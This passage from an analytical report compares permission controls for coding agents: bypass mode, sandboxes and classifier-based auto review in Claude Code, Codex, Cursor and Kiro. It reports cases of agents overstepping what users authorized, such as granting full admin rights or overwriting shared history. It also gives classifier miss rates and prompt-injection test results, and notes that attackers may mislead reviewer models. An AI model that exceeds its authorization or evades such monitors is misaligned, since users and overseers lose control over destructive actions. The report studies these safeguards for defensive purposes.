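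Even in a widely reported case, the permission setting can be unclear. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times linked a 13-hour service interruption at Amazon in December 2025 to its Kiro agent, and quoted a source who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". That phrase could describe bypass mode, automated review or broad allow rules. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It says the cause was a misconfigured role, meaning that someone had set the access rights wrongly, and that this could happen with any tool.

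Losing files doesn't necessarily persuade people to go back to approving each action. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, a user with no backups objected to the advice to switch to "Ask Every Time", even though the loss had halted their business. In the reports from Yan's sample that describe later changes, people had generally moved toward controls they could inspect. One added a script that checks every write by the agent's helpers before it runs, and others moved their rules to a place where the agent would always load them. Most reports end at the workaround, so they don't show whether people kept these habits.

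## What happened when coding tools began to ask less

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the makers of several coding agents sharply reduced the number of permission prompts, first with sandboxes and then with automated review. If people turn to bypass mode because they see too many prompts, they should have used it less after these changes.

Sandboxes would be a clearer test than automated review of whether people use bypass mode because the prompts bother them. Sandboxes leave enough prompts to hold up an overnight job, so people who only want to leave jobs running unattended would still have a reason to use bypass mode. Automated review removes nearly all prompts, so a drop in bypass mode use after it arrived could come from those people, even if they never minded the prompts.

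### Fewer prompts inside a sandbox

Anthropic announced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025. Commands inside it can write only to the project folder and can't use the network unless the user allows it. Anthropic says the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, far more than the 29% reduction Microsoft forecast for Windows 7. The 84% figure appears to come from Anthropic's internal use, and customers with other tools and habits may have seen a different reduction.

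Cursor reports a smaller effect, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Cursor says it built the sandbox as an alternative to very detailed allow rules, partly to reduce the number of interactions per task. The two percentages don't show which sandbox is better, because each depends on how often the agent asked for approval before sandboxing. The only data for Codex is the snapshot in which about one action in fourteen went beyond the sandbox. Some of the actions that stayed inside it, such as reading a project file, would probably not have needed approval anyway.

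Even an 84% reduction leaves too many prompts for unattended work. In the earlier example of an overnight job with 200 actions, each action had a 1 in 10 chance of triggering a prompt. Cutting that chance by 84% reduces the expected number of prompts from 20 to about 3, but the job has only a 4% chance of finishing without one. Real prompts probably cluster, so more jobs would finish than this suggests, but a developer who wants to leave a job running overnight would still have good reason to use bypass mode.

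The published figures don't show whether people at their desks stopped using full auto-approval. The heaviest users in Anthropic's autonomy study had the sandbox available for most of their time with Claude Code, yet they still ran more than 40% of their sessions on full auto-approval. This would count against the over-asking explanation if most of them had used the sandbox. But the sandbox was optional, and Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring, so many of these users may never have experienced the 84% reduction in prompts.

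### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, presenting it as a safer alternative to `--dangerously-skip-permissions` for long-running work.

Suppose the developer with the failing test uses auto mode and has no saved rules. The agent immediately reads the test file and edits the source file, because reading changes nothing and the developer can inspect and reverse project edits through version control. Running the tests requires a shell command, which the agent must send to a reviewing model called the classifier. The classifier also reviews web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files outside the project.

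The classifier first does a quick check and gives a one-word answer. It is instructed to block if in doubt, but most actions pass. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it answers. It blocks the action only if this second check also flags it.

Both checks assess what the user authorized as well as what could go wrong. "Can we fix this?" is treated as a question rather than permission to act. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught an internal case in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

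The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This prevents the agent from arguing for its own proposal and keeps hostile text in those files and pages away from the classifier. (A separate scan looks for hostile instructions in what the agent reads.) But it also means the classifier can lack context it needs. If the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

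Cursor, by contrast, lets its classifier open files in the project. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command like `python script.py` may be safe or unsafe depending on the script. A human reviewer would also have to open the script to judge the command, and few people do that each time an agent asks to run one.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. It may find one or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, or ends the job if it is running without an interface and nobody can answer. Auto mode blocks a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even when the user requests them. The user then has to run the command personally or leave auto mode.

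### How often it gets things wrong

Anthropic published results for the March version on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | Safe actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

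Adding the slower check makes auto mode much less disruptive, but it more than doubles the share of real overreach that goes undetected. In a job with 200 safe actions, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 17, and the two checks together about one. Replacing the human reviewer hasn't removed the conflict between interruptions and protection, although a wrongful block now usually makes the agent look for another route instead of stopping a person's work.

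Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine missed actions. If the cases were a random sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Fifty-two cases are enough to show that misses aren't very rare, but far too few to detect an improvement of a few percentage points in a later version.

The cases came only from sessions where an employee had refused an action or where it was flagged later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used them to tune the fast filter and to choose what information the classifier gets, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases. Some cases are in the set only because a person caught them, so the results can't show whether the classifier does better than a person.

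In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for people who use bypass mode, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully. In the August study with 1,053 testers, a later version missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, but those are probably easier to detect than cases where an agent goes beyond what the user approved in order to finish a task.

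OpenAI's results for Codex look similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that automated review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, and caught 99.3% of prompt injections in the main attack categories. Gomes and McPeak say that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but they don't say what share of dangerous actions it catches. Without that figure, the low block rate could mean either that the classifier is accurate or that it misses dangerous actions.

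Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same Claude models in bypass mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The test is good evidence that those models resist this set of attacks, but very weak evidence that auto mode's classifier adds protection. A trial with Apollo Research is more informative about the classifier. After Apollo shared successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

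### From an option to the default

By the end of 2026, several makers offered automated review, but only some had made it the default.

| Coding agent | Date of release | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | March 2026 | From August 14 for new sessions on individual and Team plans, and later on other plans too |
| Codex | April 2026 | Users or employers turn it on |
| Cursor | May 29, 2026 | Default for new users |
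| Kiro | November 10, 2026 | Off until the user turns it on |

GitHub's Copilot gained a similar feature in October. That month, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer versions of Claude Code no longer limit this default to certain plans.

A week before automated review arrived, Cursor went further and stopped offering new users its "Ask Every Time" setting, though they can get the same effect by leaving the list of allowed commands empty. Cursor, Claude Code and Kiro have all kept their bypass modes, so users can still choose to have no checks.

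Some Cursor users didn't want to be asked less. In the forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user objected to an approval prompt in which a box marked "Enable Auto-review" was already ticked. Clicking Run with the box ticked changed the user's general setting. Cursor accepted in its reply that this wasn't clear enough on consent. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, another reply defended the design by saying that automated review is safer for most people who "simply click Run on every command", but those people are the least likely to notice the box. A count of users who moved to automated review would have to leave out those who switched by accident.

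### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested caused harm of at least that severity in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

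These percentages don't measure how common harm was across all sessions, because they depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode and serious harm occurs in 63 of each. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contain harm. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the figure is 2.4%. They might flag more in auto mode because blocked attempts also trigger flags. Auto mode would then look more than twice as safe, even though harm was equally common in both modes. The bias could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode.

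Users also chose their own mode. Those who turned on auto mode may have been more cautious or had less to lose. But if they used it for longer and more ambitious jobs, the agent had more chances to do damage, and the comparison understates auto mode's advantage.

Under manual approval, a developer may knowingly accept an action they never requested, for example when the agent suggests deleting an old database table and the developer agrees. If the grading model counted such actions as unrequested harm, the 6.3% includes some deliberate decisions. Auto mode would have fewer of these cases, because it blocks many actions that the user hasn't authorized in a message.

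The comparison also leaves out bypass mode, which matters most for the claim that switching prompts off causes harm. If flagged bypass sessions had a rate near 6.3%, the prompts were probably preventing little, while a much higher rate would suggest that even inattentive users stop some serious mistakes. The comparison makes it less likely that auto mode is much worse than manual approval in practice, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

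### Whether people left bypass mode

No maker of a coding agent appears to have published how many people used bypass mode before and after its agent began to ask for permission less often. The nearest figures come from Anthropic. Five months after releasing auto mode, it reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. That figure lies between the auto-approval rates in its autonomy study for newer users and for the most experienced, so use might have fallen or stayed the same. The studies also covered different users and defined the setting differently.

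Still, a quarter of sessions is a lot when a mode with very few prompts exists. Some users may not have had access to auto mode yet, or may not have heard of it. Automated review also used up part of their allowance. Anthropic charged individual and Team subscribers for the classifier's extra work until August 7, and Kiro still charges for its reviews. People may have stayed in bypass mode to save money or time, or because they disliked the idea of a second model blocking their agent.

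Making auto mode the default may have moved few people off bypass mode. Anthropic left existing choices in place, although some people saw a one-time offer to switch. The change therefore mostly affected people who had never chosen a mode, most of whom had been using manual approval. Its effect on bypass mode should be easiest to see among new users. Anthropic could compare how many people who signed up just before and just after August 14 were using bypass mode a month later. Even a large difference wouldn't show whether auto mode had spared the second group annoyance or had given them another way to leave the agent running.

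Inside OpenAI, automated review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text that models process) used in the Codex desktop app by the end of April. That doesn't establish that most employees preferred it, because a few long jobs can use as many tokens as many short ones. Employees may also have had limited choice. Settings that OpenAI has published for its own use require Codex to run in a sandbox, which rules out Full Access, its bypass mode. If those settings were already in force in April, the figure isn't evidence that employees gave up Full Access voluntarily.

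Customers' statements give some idea of people's motives. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode, and only Gusto's account suggests that it drew people away from bypass mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, wanted the pace of bypass mode without its risks and calls auto mode "the better choice". Kunsman works in sessions of about twenty minutes and wasn't looking for longer, unattended runs, which fits the over-asking explanation well.

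Nuro's engineers hated approving prompts, but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow. Before auto mode existed, the engineer Kai Zhou had started building an alternative that used a small model to approve routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At Garner Health, the main complaint was having to maintain lists of approved commands. At both companies, auto mode seems to have replaced manual approval or these lists, not bypass mode.

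Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a block by auto mode, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the classifier is useful. The blocks could also be mistakes. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. Gusto would have to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

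Some of these people still choose to answer prompts. Kunsman checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Zhou does so when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. They object only to prompts about things they don't care about, as reasoned neglect predicts. But Anthropic selected these customers to promote auto mode, so people who had stayed in bypass mode were unlikely to appear.

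### Replacing the human check or repairing it

Critics of automated review can accept that people read prompts badly. Wang and colleagues argue that toolmakers should improve human review rather than remove it. They divide the security measures in 59 papers and 21 agent systems into five categories.

| Security measure | Papers | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
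| Approval of actions while the agent works | 5 | 15 |
| Rules written in advance | 13 | 14 |
| Labels marking data as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| A model checking actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

Part of their case is that companies had independently settled on measures involving people, while none relied on a model to judge the user's intent. This argument has held up poorly since their survey ended in April 2026. By the end of August, both Claude Code and Cursor had made something very close to that kind of model judgment their default. The companies may have used human approval mainly because the models weren't good enough yet.

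Their argument about missing information holds up better. A user's request rarely covers every decision an agent will face, and even a perfect model can't know what the user never wrote down. Most of the misses Anthropic examined involved this kind of missing information, namely whether the user had agreed to something. Wang and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead a reviewer built on similar technology. Better models might not remove either problem.

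The defenders' best reply is that users who know the answer still can't help if they don't read the prompt. Wang and colleagues largely agree that current prompts fail in this way. They want agents to ask only about risky actions, to clear up ambiguities before the work starts, and to let users narrow permissions as well as widen them. They compare this to browser security warnings, which researchers made more effective by simplifying their language and showing them less often.

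Giri and Raina report that during a week of internal use at Amazon, Kiro's permission rules settled about 70% of actions and a model reviewed the other 30%. The model sent the user only the cases it couldn't settle, which were about 2% of those it reviewed, or roughly one action in 170 overall. These figures show that users see fewer prompts, but they don't measure whether users answer them better. In Yan's experiment, people whose assistant asked only when unsure approved slightly more overreach than people who answered every prompt.

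Others accept removing the prompts but object to replacing them with a model. Willison doubts AI-based protection against prompt injection because it can give different results for the same input, and he prefers a sandbox with fixed limits. Gomes and McPeak tested Cursor's classifier for this problem by running the same cases repeatedly to find any that it sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked. They then clarified its instructions, which made it more consistent but didn't turn it into a fixed rule. The makers of the code editor Zed also argue that agents can't be trusted to determine what a user would want, and they run its agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default.

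OpenAI uses both a sandbox and automated review. Codex keeps its sandbox on during automated review, so a wrong approval lets only one action out of the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues don't claim that automated review can guarantee security, and Anthropic says that protection by a model isn't enough on its own, so the disagreement is mostly about defaults. Claude Code now starts in auto mode, but its sandbox was still optional when Zhong and colleagues compared the agents. Many users may therefore have automated review, which is less predictable, without the fixed limits of a sandbox.

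Another approach is to let the agent act first and make its changes easy to undo. YoloFS, an experimental file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds all of the agent's file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed, so that the agent can reverse a mistake. In 11 tasks where a routine command secretly damaged files, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3 it took the damage for normal behavior, but the user could still reject the changes. Across 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of times the user had to respond from 0.9 to 0.4 without lowering the success rate, although Codex also averaged 0.4 without it. A program answered the prompts in these tests, so they don't show how carefully people would read the list of changes at the end, and people might approve a long list without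 reading it. Undoing file changes can't take back a sent email or a leaked password, which is why YoloFS keeps its prompts for sensitive files.
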